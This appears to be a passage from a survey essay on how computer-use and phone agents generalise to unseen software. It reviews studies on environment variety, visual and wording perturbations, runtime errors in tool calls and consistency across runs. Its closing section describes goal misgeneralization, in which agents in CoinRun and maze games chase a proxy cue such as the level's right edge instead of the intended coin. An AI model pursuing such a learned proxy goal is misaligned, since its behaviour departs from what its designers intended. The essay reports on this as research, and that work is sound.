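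In almost every game, agents trained on few levels did much better on those levels than on new ones. The gap shrank as the number of training levels grew, but closing it took as many as 10,000 levels. In many games, once the training set was large enough, adding levels also improved performance on the training levels, even though agents practised less on each one.

Cobbe and colleagues also trained agents on one fixed sequence of levels, starting from the first level in every episode. The agents became competent at the first several levels and appeared to be making progress. Tests on randomly chosen levels showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

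All levels of a Procgen game have the same rules and controls. They are more like different documents in one word processor than different programs, so the figure of 10,000 levels is little help in estimating how many programs a computer-use agent needs to train on.

Adding training programs should help most at first, while common features are still missing from the training set. Suppose 5% of programs save changes automatically, and an agent learns to handle this only if at least one training program does it. A random set of 10 programs has a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of including such a program, and a set of 80 has a 98% chance. If only one program in 200 has the feature, a set of 80 has just a 33% chance of including one. Rare features may therefore stay missing for much longer, with little effect on the average score.

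### More programs with the same amount of data

The equivalent experiment for software keeps the number of training trajectories fixed and changes how many programs they come from. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct version for computer-use agents in *CUA-Gym*. They built 94 imitation web applications, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 carry out tasks in them, and kept only the successful runs. They trained separate copies of a 35-billion-parameter model to imitate three sets of runs: 3,000 from 10 applications, 3,000 from 80 applications, and 6,000 from the same 80.

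On the repaired version of OSWorld, increasing the number of training applications from 10 to 80 improved performance modestly, while doubling the number of trajectories improved it substantially more. The training applications were websites and most of the test takes place in desktop programs, so variety might help more on a test that is closer to the training.

Wang, Lu and colleagues conclude that more trajectories can't replace a wider range of applications. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because they didn't train a model on 6,000 trajectories from 10 applications. Such a model might have done as well as the one trained on 80 applications.

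The main experiment used reinforcement learning on both the web applications and 16 desktop programs. Two models gained 7.6 and 10.4 points on OSWorld, but only 3.7 and 2.0 points on WebArena, a browser test whose websites were not in the training set. The larger OSWorld gains may be partly due to training on similar desktop programs, though the tests also differ in other ways.

Research on other kinds of agent provides some support for variety. *POSEIDON* (2026) describes agents that learn scientific computing tasks from code repositories. The agents' performance improved consistently as the number of repositories grew, with the number of trajectories, their average difficulty and the mix of task types held fixed. Controlling difficulty matters because a new program may help simply by supplying tasks of a more useful difficulty.

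*Agent-World* (2026) reports that the average score of agents that call software tools rose on four tests from 18.4% with no training environments to 38.5% with 1,978, with smaller gains after 500. *EnvFactory* (2026) also reports diminishing returns, since going from 50 to 75 environments helped more than going from 75 to 85, but the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10. New environments usually bring new tasks, so curves like these isolate the effect of variety only if the total amount of data stays fixed.

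### When more environments don't help

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* that adding environments can reduce performance. They collected 200 visual environments, which were not desktop programs, and trained models on different numbers of them with the same total computing budget. Performance went up and down as the number of environments grew.

They then compared training on all 200 environments with training on two sets of 30, one random and one selected to cover many different abilities. The table gives a 4-billion-parameter model's scores on environments outside the training pool, for tasks that need one response and tasks that need several.

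| Training set | One response | Several responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 9.5 |
| All 200 environments | 17.6 | 8.3 |
| 30 at random | 17.9 | 7.1 |
| 30 selected | 21.0 | 12.2 |

Training on all 200 gave roughly the same results as training on 30 random ones. The selected set did better than both, and did so again with an 8-billion-parameter model.

To make the selection, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5 break down recorded runs into the abilities each environment required, such as identifying a target's position. They then built up a set S by repeatedly adding the environment e with the highest value of

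λ₁ · NewCoverage(e, S) − λ₂ · Redundancy(e, S) − λ₃ · Conflict(e, S).

The first term rewards abilities that S doesn't yet cover, and the second penalizes similarity to an environment already in S. The third uses gradients, the directions in which training on each environment would change the model. If two gradients point in opposite directions, training on one environment tends to undo what the model learned from the other. Without this conflict term, the scores fell to 18.5 and 6.8, about the same as for the random set.

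Conflicts were worse when models had to read images. Training one model on a mixture of environments, instead of a separate model on each, lowered the average score from 70.4 to 69.5 when the model received a text description of the scene, and from 48.4 to 43.2 when it received images. This is a reason to be cautious about agents that work from screenshots.

The fixed training budget may explain part of the poor result with 200 environments, since each received less than a sixth of the training it would have had in a set of 30. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that some environments may have had too little training. Procgen agents also had a fixed budget and still benefited from more levels, but those levels shared one set of rules. Office programs share many conventions but conflict on some, so they probably fall between the two cases.

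### Unseen phone apps

In *Trace2World*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether practice in one set of apps helps in another. They rebuilt 50 phone apps as simulations from 1,570 recordings of people using the real ones. They then trained a 9-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning in 40 of the simulated apps and kept the other ten for testing.

Training on 40 apps raised the model's success rate on 176 tasks in ten unseen apps from 39.2% to 52.8%, a gain of 13.6 points. On new tasks in the training apps, the gain was 21.6 points. The two groups of tasks may differ in difficulty, although the untrained model did about equally well on both. Much of what the model learned carried over to the unseen apps. These came from the same ten broad domains as the rest of the collection, so the model had probably practised in apps of the same kind.

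After training on 1,280 tasks, the model succeeded on 44.3% of tasks in unseen apps. Training on another 768 tasks, which the researchers adapted to its weaknesses, raised this to 52.8%. All of the training tasks used the same 40 apps, so more than half of the improvement on unseen apps came from further training without any new apps.

The choice of training tasks also mattered. On the full test, the final model succeeded 61.1% of the time. A model trained for equally long on tasks from the same generator, but without adapting them to its weaknesses, reached 56.9%. One that kept training on the original tasks reached 52.2%.

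Some of the improvement may come from habits that are useful in any app. The model got stuck in a loop in 8.5% of attempts, down from 16.1%. An agent could learn from a single app to stop repeating a useless tap, and that habit would help it in every other app.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues also found that the accuracy of the simulations affected how much of the gain reached real phones. They compared two versions of the simulated apps, one that a checker compared with recordings of the real apps and one that the system checked with its own tests. Training on the first version raised success by 16.7 points in simulation and 15.7 points on real phones, while training on the second raised it by 17.7 points in simulation and 9.7 points on real phones.

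Even a small error in a simulated app can teach an agent the wrong behaviour. When a user turns off quick payment in the real Meituan app, the first tap opens a confirmation screen. In a simulation the researchers built with a rival method, the same tap changed the setting immediately. An agent trained there would learn to stop one step too early, and adding more apps with similar errors would not correct that habit.

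### From synthesized programs to OSWorld

Jin and colleagues ran a similar test on desktop software with their 182 generated programs. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model to imitate successful runs in those programs and tested it on 244 OSWorld tasks in eight real programs. Pass@3 rose from 41.39% (101 tasks) to 56.97% (139 tasks).

For comparison, they trained a second copy on trajectories from OSWorld's own applications and a third on both sets. Each single-source set had 3,715 trajectories, and the combined set had twice as many. They also tested all the models on 120 tasks in programs from the synthesized library.

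| Training data | OSWorld, pass@3 | OSWorld, mean score | Synthesized test, pass@3 | Synthesized test, mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4% | 28.4% | 25.8% | 14.4% |
| OSWorld applications | 61.5% | 48.1% | 33.3% | 20.8% |
| Synthesized programs | 57.0% | 46.8% | 40.0% | 26.7% |
| Both | 58.6% | 47.1% | 47.5% | 32.5% |

On OSWorld, the mean score over three single attempts at each task rose by 18.4 points with synthesized training, more than the 15.6-point rise in pass@3. This suggests that the improvement does not depend on counting a task as solved after one success in three.

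The choice of measure affects the comparison between sources more. Training on OSWorld's applications gave an advantage over training on synthesized programs of 4.5 points in pass@3 but only 1.3 points in the mean score. The 1.3-point difference is small compared with the variation between runs, since the model trained on OSWorld's applications scored between 45.8% and 50.0% in its three runs. With the same number of trajectories, training on unfamiliar synthesized programs was about as useful as training on the programs in the test.

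This is the best evidence here that synthesized programs can teach skills that carry over to real ones. It is weaker evidence that variety helps, because the two training sets differ in much more than the number of programs. Jin and colleagues never compared training on a few synthesized programs with training on many.

Part of the improvement probably came from imitating a stronger model, regardless of which software it was using. On the synthesized test, training on the synthesized programs raised the mean score by 12.2 points, while training on OSWorld's applications raised it by 6.4. So demonstrations in other programs gave about half the gain. They might teach a model to format its actions correctly, check its work or continue until the task is complete.

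The amount of data may also explain some of the results. The model trained on both sets did best on the synthesized test, but it had twice as many trajectories. On OSWorld, it didn't beat the models trained on a single set by more than chance could explain. In the experiment by Wang, Lu and colleagues, by contrast, doubling the data clearly helped.

The OSWorld programs were new to the model trained on synthesized software, but all eight have a counterpart among the twelve synthesized categories. The result therefore shows transfer between programs of the same type, such as from one spreadsheet program to another. It doesn't show how the model would do with a type of software missing from its training.

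The gains also varied widely between programs, which the averages don't show. Of the 38 additional OSWorld tasks that the model solved, 29 were in the browser Chrome, the image editor GIMP and the code editor VS Code. Only four were in the spreadsheet and slide programs, which had 94 tasks between them.

On the synthesized test, pass@3 fell after training from 20% to 10% on table tasks and from 30% to 20% on slide tasks. Each category has only ten tasks, so each fall is a single task. The mean score on slide tasks didn't change, and on table tasks it fell from four successes in 30 attempts to two. These results show no improvement on tables and slides, although the overall score rose by 14 points, but they aren't good evidence that training made the model worse at either.

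A large improvement in one category can be just as uncertain. With both training sets, pass@3 on table tasks rose to 50%, but the three individual runs solved 50%, 10% and 10% of the tasks.

### From simulated apps to real phones

Real apps depend on live accounts and remote servers, which makes testing harder than in OSWorld or the simulated phone apps. *GUI-GENESIS* (Cao, Ran and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 149 tasks in the small apps that run inside WeChat. A coding model built a separate web application for each of 969 training tasks, using a recording of an agent attempting the task in the real app.

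After reinforcement learning in these imitations, the agent completed 42.28% of the test tasks in the real apps (63 tasks). An agent trained in the real apps did practically the same, completing 40.94% (61 tasks). Before either kind of training, the model completed 36.91%.

The training reward differed too. A program checked the results in the imitations, while a vision-language model, which sometimes made mistakes, judged them in the real apps. More reliable rewards could have made up for less realistic apps. Variety probably doesn't explain the result, because the imitations reproduced the same kinds of task and didn't offer a wider range of software. The imitations were clearly faster and cheaper to train on, with about a tenth of the delay per step and a saving of more than $28,000 for each pass through the training data.

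Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *MobileGym*, measured the reality gap before and after training. Their simulated phone has 28 apps, and a 4-billion-parameter model practised on 160 types of task in them. Its success rate on 256 other types of task rose from 9.4% to 22.2%. The researchers then ran 59 of the test tasks on a real phone:

| | Simulator | Real phone | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.9% | 32.2% | 1.7 points |
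| After training | 76.7% | 72.9% | 3.8 points |

About 95% of the improvement in simulation carried over to the phone. In one task on Reddit, the untrained model kept tapping a disabled "Post" button. The trained model first chose the required label for the post, then completed the task.

Wu and colleagues chose the 59 tasks based on results in simulation. They started with 67 tasks: 26 that training had clearly helped with, 21 that the model could usually do both before and after training, and 20 in between. They left out eight that were unsafe or impossible to reproduce on the phone. The model usually failed the other 189 test tasks both before and after training, and it failed all 15 of those that the researchers tried on the phone.

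The results show that skills learned in the simulator can work on a real phone, but the 41-point improvement on the phone applies only to the quarter of the test on which the model had some success. The training and test tasks also came from the same collection of apps, so the experiment mainly tested transfer from simulated apps to their real counterparts.

An agent may not learn to do new tasks even within the same apps. In *Practice in Text, Act in Pixels*, Xu and Wang (2026) trained policies on 29 task templates in nine of MobileGym's apps. A template is a type of task, such as deleting an alarm, and each instance fills in different details. When the policies received an accurate text description of the screen, the best group completed 87.5% of new instances of these templates. They mostly failed on new templates, even with accurate descriptions.

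Xu and Wang also trained a separate model to turn screenshots into text descriptions, which greatly improved performance on the familiar templates. The simulator draws a repeated screen identically each time, so they tried looking up the stored description whenever a screen matched one from training. This achieved 70% of the improvement. The model misread fewer items than before on apps left out of its training, but the agent's success rate on those apps didn't measurably improve.

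### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A better experiment would vary the number of applications and the amount of data independently. Wang, Lu and colleagues already have three of the four combinations needed and lack only 6,000 trajectories from 10 applications.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that success on unseen programs is 50% with 3,000 training trajectories from 10 applications, 52% with 3,000 from 80, and 57% with 6,000 from 80. The untested combination is 6,000 trajectories from 10 applications. If it gives 55%, the wider range of applications adds two points with either amount of data. If it gives 51%, the wider range adds two points with 3,000 trajectories but six with 6,000, and doubling the data from 10 applications adds only one point. The three existing results are consistent with both cases.

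All the training sets should come from the same teacher and have the same average difficulty and mix of tasks, as in *POSEIDON*. Training one model only on demonstrations from a single program would also help, because its improvement on other programs would show how much an agent can learn from a strong teacher without a variety of programs. Repeating the comparison with reinforcement learning would be another check. Wang, Lu and colleagues used imitation because they considered reinforcement learning too expensive.

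Researchers should repeat each condition with several random selections of programs, because a single set of ten might happen to resemble the test programs or contain conflicts like those Zhu and colleagues found. In their experiment, which 30 environments they chose mattered more than whether they used 30 random ones or all 200.

The researchers could measure the effect of overlapping categories by training two models. They would remove every spreadsheet program from the first model's training set and the same number of randomly chosen programs from the second's, then replace the lost trajectories in both. If the first model does much worse than the second on an unfamiliar spreadsheet program, the second was relying on practice with similar programs. SoftwareGym's twelve categories would make this fairly easy to test.

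The test should also use the same tasks in different programs, so that a change in the score is due to the program and not the task. The benchmark in *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (2026) does this with 52 phone apps in ten categories. It reports the difference in success between a standard app and its alternatives, and the standard deviation of success across the alternatives.

The spread of success rates across unseen programs is especially useful for judging robustness. If varied training produces robust competence, these rates should become more similar as well as higher on average. If an agent improved greatly on browsers and code editors but barely on spreadsheets, its average would rise but the spread would grow.

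## Randomizing appearance, wording and errors

When an agent fails in an unfamiliar program, the cause may be the menus, the icons, the wording of the buttons or a harder task. Researchers can narrow down the cause by changing one thing at a time while keeping the program and the target the same. Training on controlled changes like these is domain randomization in the strict sense. It is the software equivalent of changing the wall textures of a simulated corridor in every episode.

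### One web page in four versions

In *GUI-Perturbed*, Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) tested grounding on saved copies of real web pages. Each copy kept the page's underlying structure, so they could alter the page, display it again in a browser and still know where the target was. They took 390 steps from recorded browsing tasks and used four versions of each page: the original, one at 70% zoom, one with smaller text, and one with random styling and shuffled buttons. Reviewers kept only steps whose target was clear in all four versions.

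Each page also had two instructions. One named the target, as in "Click on 'Submit' button", and the other gave its position, as in "Click on the button above 'Email'". The model saw a single screenshot and had to pick the point to click, so poor planning or an earlier mistake couldn't affect the result.

The three models have 7 billion parameters each and share a common origin. Qwen2.5-VL is a general model for text and images, UI-TARS-1.5 is a version with extensive further training on interfaces, and GTA1 adds reinforcement learning that rewards clicks inside the target. On the original pages, they scored as follows:

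| Model | Target named | Target described by position | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 86.9% | 45.0% | 42 points |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 91.0% | 35.0% | 56 points |
| GTA1 | 92.8% | 65.8% | 27 points |

Interface training made UI-TARS-1.5 better than Qwen2.5-VL at finding named targets, by 4 points, but worse at finding described ones, by 10 points. Letting UI-TARS-1.5 reason in writing before answering reduced the gap between named and described targets from 63 points to 49, so the model had often failed to use information that was in the screenshot. But GTA1 did worse with reasoning in every condition.

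Some of this difference arises because one instruction is harder to follow, not because the model is brittle. The correct click is the same for both instructions, but a model given the target's name can look for matching text, while a model given a description of the target's position has to find a neighbouring element and then work out a direction.

Zooming out to 70% is a fairer test because it leaves the request unchanged. All three models scored 3 to 8 points lower, and the drop was statistically significant in 9 of 12 comparisons. Some clicks landed where the target had been at full size. Restyling caused a significant drop in only one of 12 comparisons, and smaller text caused none.

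### Accuracy and consistency

Restyling barely changed the average, but it changed whether the answer was right for about one prediction in seven. Let b be the share of predictions that go from right to wrong after a change, and c the share that go from wrong to right. The loss of accuracy is b − c, while the flip rate, a measure of inconsistency, is b + c. Over all models and instructions, there were 4,680 pairs of predictions for each change:

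| Change | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Loss of accuracy | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% zoom | 485 | 241 | 5.2 points | 15.5% |
| Restyling | 378 | 320 | 1.2 points | 14.9% |
| Smaller text | 267 | 233 | 0.7 points | 10.7% |

Zooming and restyling flipped almost the same number of predictions, but only zooming lowered the average much, because twice as many of its flips were for the worse.

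The flip rate matters to anyone who relies on a routine that already works. The models were right about 69% of the time on the original pages, and restyling made about 12% of those correct predictions wrong. If a routine needs ten clicks that all worked on a website's old design, and each now has an independent 12% chance of failing, the whole routine will succeed only about 28% of the time unless the agent corrects its mistakes. Restyling may also fix clicks that used to fail, but this routine had none.

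Some flips may have nothing to do with the change, because a model whose answers are partly random can give two different answers for the same screenshot. A second attempt on the unchanged page would show how many flips to expect from randomness alone.

Wording has a similar effect even when the information stays the same. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *BiGrounder*, wrote four equivalent instructions for each of 564 targets. Qwen3-VL-4B found 65.3% of the targets with the original wording. It found 73.4% with at least one of the four wordings and 56.0% with each of the four. For about one target in six, then, success depended on the wording.

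### Training on altered pages

Wang and colleagues also tested whether training on altered pages would help. They trained UI-TARS-1.5 with low-rank adaptation, which keeps the model's original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. The model then uses W + BA in place of a weight matrix W. The experiment used rank 8, so B has eight columns and A has eight rows, and the correction can combine only eight patterns. This meant training 0.042% of the model's parameters.

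| Training examples | Accuracy on original pages | Loss at 70% zoom, target named | Loss at 70% zoom, target described |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 5.6 points | 5.4 points |
| 6,500 altered | 63.1% | 5.5 points | 5.6 points |
| 25,000 altered, one pass | 62.9% | 5.5 points | 5.4 points |
| 25,000 altered, three passes | 61.4% | 5.9 points | 5.8 points |
| 25,000 from existing datasets, one pass | 62.9% | 5.8 points | 5.4 points |

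Each accuracy figure is an average over 1,560 predictions, so a difference of 0.2 points is about three predictions. The smaller training set therefore made no measurable difference. Three passes through the larger set did more harm, with about 30 fewer correct predictions here and accuracy roughly 6 points lower on desktop screenshots from another test, ScreenSpot-v2.

One pass through the 25,000 examples lowered accuracy by 0.4 points and three passes lowered it by 1.9, so the amount of training may matter more than the number of different examples. Wang and colleagues conclude instead that more data made the model worse.

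More importantly, the model remained just as sensitive to zoom. Even a model trained only on restyled pages lost as much accuracy from restyling as before. Real screenshots from five existing datasets didn't help either, which led Wang and colleagues to suspect the training method. Another possibility is that UI-TARS-1.5 had little left to learn from 25,000 more examples, since it had already trained on millions.

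### Randomized desktops

*DeskForge* (Gurbuz, Nassar and colleagues, 2026) also used low-rank adaptation at rank 8 and saw large gains. Its system opens real Linux applications, fills them with content and arranges the windows, using one of seven themes and one of seven screen resolutions. It then clicks on visible controls and records the screen before and after each click. A language model uses these records to write short, ordinary and detailed versions of the instructions.

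They trained four models on 200,000 of these examples in a single pass. For testing, they held back one theme, one resolution and three applications. The table gives each model's accuracy before and after training.

| Model | New scenes, familiar settings | New theme | New applications | New resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 78.6% → 90.1% | 74.0% → 87.4% | 76.1% → 87.5% | 76.3% → 85.2% |
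| InternVL3.5-8B | 65.0% → 87.4% | 59.3% → 83.4% | 61.5% → 83.8% | 47.6% → 71.1% |
| UI-R1-3B | 41.3% → 88.3% | 40.2% → 84.3% | 35.6% → 83.8% | 34.9% → 82.1% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 16.3% → 89.0% | 12.1% → 85.4% | 14.2% → 84.5% | 6.6% → 81.6% |

Gemma's large improvement probably includes learning the required answer format, since invalid answers count as wrong. But all four models also improved on five outside tests, by an average of 1.5 to 24.9 points. Training also helped Qwen complete whole tasks when a separate model planned each action and Qwen only had to find the target. The number of web tasks completed rose from 31 to 50 out of 119. On the 100 long tasks in *OpenApps* (2025), a set of apps with adjustable appearance and content, it rose from 3 to 15.

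DeskForge's data is clearly useful, but the experiment doesn't show that visual variety is the reason. Gurbuz and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on 200,000 examples with a single theme and resolution. Such a model might have improved nearly as much just from practising on crowded screens, which contain 132 labelled elements on average. The benefit of training did grow with crowding, as Qwen gained 9.7 points with one application on the screen and 14.3 points with four or more.

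The unfamiliar settings were also similar to those used in training. The new theme is one of four modelled on macOS, and the other three were in the training set. The new resolution lies between the smallest and largest in training. Even so, after training, every model did worst at the new resolution. Before training, InternVL scored 17 points lower there than with familiar settings, and after training it scored 16 points lower. For Qwen, this difference grew from 2 points to 5.

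These differences don't measure sensitivity to resolution alone, because the test didn't show the same screens at two sizes. The screens with unfamiliar settings contained more elements, about 155 to 189 per screen, compared with 125 for those with familiar settings. Still, the models became much more accurate in every setting without clearly becoming less sensitive to a change of setting.

### Misleading descriptions and runtime errors

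A test that uses single screenshots can't show how an agent responds when a request times out. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, tested this with models that call software tools, which means that they output the name of a function and its inputs instead of a click. They took 199 tasks from five existing tests and disturbed them in 22 ways, each with a precedent in a reported software fault or a published study. The disturbances fall into four groups, according to which part of the decision process they affect:

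| Part | Example | Typical loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The user's request contains typing errors | Under 5 points |
| Action | A second tool has the same name as the right one | 10 to 20 points |
| Reward | A rival tool has "Budget" in its name but a higher listed cost | About 40 points |
| Transition | The first call returns an error, such as a timeout | About 30 points |

The reward group changes the names and descriptions that a model uses to determine which tool is better, but not how the test scores an answer. The typical mistake was to rely on an attractive name even though the description contradicted it.

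Among the 21 models, larger ones weren't consistently more robust. Runtime errors lowered Qwen3-32B's success rate by 38 percentage points and Qwen3-8B's by 29. The larger model did better under ordinary conditions, but both succeeded about 38% of the time after an error.

Liu and colleagues found almost the opposite order for phone agents in *AndroidReality*, where display changes hurt performance most and failed actions least. The two studies use similar categories for quite different problems. A typing error leaves a request readable, while a more compact display moves the button the agent has to tap. Phone agents tend to repeat a failed tap by default, whereas a tool-calling model receives an error message and has to decide whether to try again. A small loss from "observation" changes in one kind of agent is therefore little evidence of how well another kind will handle them.

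### Learning to retry without seeing an error

Zhou and colleagues then tried domain randomization as a remedy. They started from ToolRL, a published method that trains models with Group Relative Policy Optimization, rewarding correct tool names and inputs. To create ToolRL-DR, they replaced ToolRL's 4,000 ordinary training examples with about the same number of altered ones, covering every group of disturbances except runtime errors. The table compares four versions of the same 3-billion-parameter model.

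| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy after a runtime error | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the training below | 60.8% | 37.1% | 23.7 points |
| Imitation, ordinary examples | 59.8% | 2.1% | 57.7 points |
| Reinforcement learning, ordinary examples | 63.8% | 32.3% | 31.5 points |
| Reinforcement learning, altered examples | 64.3% | 41.2% | 23.1 points |

Randomization reduced the accuracy lost to runtime errors by about 27% compared with reinforcement learning on ordinary examples, even though the randomized training included no such errors. However, the loss was only 23.7 points before any of this training, so randomization mostly avoided a weakness that ordinary training had introduced. It also made the model 4 points more accurate after an error than it was before training.

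A second model, trained on a set that was half ordinary examples, lost 23.2 points, nearly the same as the first. The result is therefore less likely to be due to chance in a single training run.

Training on a disturbance did not always help agents handle it, and they could improve without such training. Misleading descriptions and rival tools were both in the training set, but the loss from misleading descriptions fell from 45.0 to 33.1 points while the loss from rival tools stayed at about 14. In a further test, training on altered requests and rival tools alone raised accuracy with misleading descriptions from 18.8% to 23.0%. A training set of the same size that included misleading descriptions raised it to 30.3%, so training without them gave a little over a third of that gain.

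Zhou and colleagues attribute the improvement with runtime errors to greater persistence. Out of 1,194 attempts, failures fell from 808 to 702. The model gave up without another call about 240 times, down from 380, while wrong calls rose from 428 to about 462. One would expect this if the model tried again more often and usually chose correctly when it did. But persistence only describes the change in behaviour. None of the training examples contained a failed call, so it is unclear why altered names and descriptions would teach a model to persist.

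The scoring also favours persistence, because a model gets full credit for calling the correct tool again, whatever the error was. In real use, repeating a call won't fix a rejected password, and repeating a payment that timed out may charge the customer twice. The error always came at the first call of a short task, so the test doesn't measure whether an agent forty clicks into a job can work out what the failed action changed, which it has to do before it can safely repeat it. Zhou and colleagues trained only a 3-billion-parameter model, so the effect might be different in a larger one.

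### Why the training results differ

The size of the update can't fully explain why training failed in *GUI-Perturbed*, because DeskForge's models improved with updates of the same rank. They were also trained on eight times as many examples, and most had more room to improve. On DeskForge's test screens, UI-TARS-1.5 averaged 65%, while three of DeskForge's four models averaged between 12% and 58% before training. The fourth, Qwen3.5-4B, started at 76% and still gained 11 points.

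Gurbuz and colleagues mainly report higher accuracy, whereas Wang and colleagues also report how much accuracy a model loses when the same page changes. The two studies' results on this loss are closer than they first appear, since DeskForge's models kept much of their disadvantage at an unfamiliar resolution.

Reinforcement learning seems to preserve consistency better than imitation does. The clearest evidence comes from the 3-billion-parameter model in *AgentRobustBench*, which almost never recovered from an error after being trained to imitate ordinary examples. Reinforcement learning on ordinary examples did far less damage.

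Shi and colleagues found a smaller difference of the same kind. They measured the gap between the share of targets a model finds with at least one of four wordings and the share it finds with all four. Supervised training on about 4.5 million examples narrowed this gap only from 17.4 to 16.8 points, and adding reinforcement learning with fixed instructions narrowed it to 16.3. Their full method, in which the model writes new instructions for a known target and then practises finding the target from them, narrowed it to 14.8. The model earns a reward for a new instruction only if the meaning stays close to the original and at least one of four attempts finds the target. The drop from 16.3 to 14.8 points is about eight targets out of 564, so the advantage of fresh wordings over fixed ones is uncertain.

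However, reinforcement learning doesn't remove every sensitivity. GTA1 was the best of the three models in *GUI-Perturbed* at following instructions that identify a target by its position, but zooming out lowered its score on them by 7.9 points, a larger drop than either of the other models had.

The choice of what to vary probably matters too. A model can learn to ignore a new colour scheme, but after a zoom it has to read the target's new coordinates from the screenshot. *CaPtain* (2026) describes a robot model that was trained on data in which object positions hardly changed and learned to output positions without using the camera image. It regained the ability to locate objects after training with widely varied positions and random lighting. A developer who varies only desktop themes may leave the same shortcut available.

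### Larger and newer models

Larger commercial models cope better with cosmetic changes, but their consistency can suffer more than their average score. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran three models on OSWorld. They compared three runs on an unchanged desktop with one run on an unchanged desktop plus two on desktops with cosmetic differences.

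| Model | Average success, unchanged | Average success, with changes | All three runs succeed, unchanged | All three runs succeed, with changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 56.1% | 45.4% | 41.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 67.5% | 61.2% | 55.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.8% | 51.6% | 35.7% | 35.5% |

Claude's average fell by 2.7 points, while the share of tasks it completed in all three runs fell by 5.5 points. It was the only model with a statistically significant decline. The effect of the changes may be somewhat larger, because one of the three runs in the changed set used the original desktop.

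Most of the inconsistency appeared even without cosmetic changes. On the unchanged desktop, Claude succeeded in 70.2% of runs but completed only 61.2% of tasks in every one of its three runs. A flip rate therefore needs a baseline from repeated runs under identical conditions.

More intrusive changes still seriously reduce task completion. *RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested seven agents with 42 kinds of disturbance, including pop-ups, delays and inconsistent labels. The share of tasks that an agent completed at least once in three attempts fell by 13.8% to 78.6% of its original value. Six of the agents used GPT-5.5 and the other used Claude Opus 4.8, so much of this range must come from the software around the model and from differences between the web and phone tasks. Each run was also limited to ten steps, so closing three pop-ups used almost a third of them even if the agent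 made no mistakes.

Agents often took a substantially different route in the disturbed environment, even when they succeeded in both the disturbed and undisturbed versions. They may have been adapting sensibly, since a pop-up requires an extra click, or the difference may be the same variation that appears between runs on an unchanged desktop.

These tests measure how sensitive larger models are, but not whether randomized training would help them. No published experiment seems to have compared models of this size trained with and without varied appearance, so the evidence on training comes from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

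## Shortcuts that varied training leaves in place

Random colour schemes don't always stop an agent from relying on colour. Suppose a program generator picks new colours for every program but always makes the confirm button the brightest in its dialog box. An agent can then pass every task that needs a confirmation by clicking the brightest button, without reading any labels. Like always clicking the button on the right, this habit can fail in real software.

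Training removes a shortcut like this only if the shortcut fails in some training environment. Let π_task be a policy that reads the labels and π_cue one that clicks the brightest button. If

J(π_cue, ξ) = J(π_task, ξ) for every ξ that training can sample,

then the two policies have the same average score, however many environments the developer draws. The score gives training no reason to prefer reading, and the agent may learn whichever rule is easier. If the generator chose each button's colour independently, the brightest button in a two-button dialog box would be the right one only half the time, and the shortcut would be no better than guessing.

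### A coin that was always on the right

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) and later included in Procgen. The agent starts at the far left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, its only source of reward. The levels vary widely, but the coin is always at the far right.

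In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the end, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization: the agent keeps its skills in a new environment but acts as if it were pursuing a different reward. They distinguish it from capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck or dies.

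A success rate can hide this kind of shortcut, because an agent that runs to the right often touches the coin on the way. In *CoinRun* (2023), researchers trained an agent on 100,000 levels, and it collected the coin in 59.13% of levels after they moved the coin. But a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%, and the researchers suggest that the trained agent may have gained the other 3.63 percentage points just by avoiding hazards. The trained agent didn't seek out the coin and kept running after passing it.

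Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of agents, varying the share of levels in which the coin was placed randomly. Random placement in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the agents' tendency to run past the coin, and larger shares reduced that tendency further. The levels had always differed in terrain and enemies, but an agent could not learn from those differences that its goal was the coin rather than the right-hand end of the level.

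The 2% of levels had coins in the same kinds of place as the test levels, so these agents had at least some practice in the test conditions. The test was harder in a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). An agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level then collected coins anywhere in the level. Fairly little variation was enough in that case because the coin's position varied.

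Other games gave similar results:

| Game | Constant feature in training | Change in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese | Cheese in the upper right corner | Cheese anywhere | Agent went to the upper right corner |
| Maze with a line | The target was a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Agent usually chose the gem (89% of the time) |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Agent collected surplus keys before opening the last chests |

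In the first maze, the researchers also placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged it. The agent did better on fully random mazes as the region grew, but it kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large. So there is no general figure for how much variation along the right axis is enough.

It can also be hard to tell which cue an agent has learned. The coin in CoinRun was always next to a wall, so an agent might have been heading for the wall. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through it all 114 times, which suggests that it had learned to move right. However, a second network inside the same agent, which estimated future reward, gave its highest values to positions next to the wall, so the two networks had learned different shortcuts.

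Several cues on a screen often identify the same button. If the confirming button is always the brightest, the largest and the furthest to the right, an agent can still find it by size and position after its colour is randomized. The developer has to vary all three cues to remove the shortcut.

### When a few exceptions are enough

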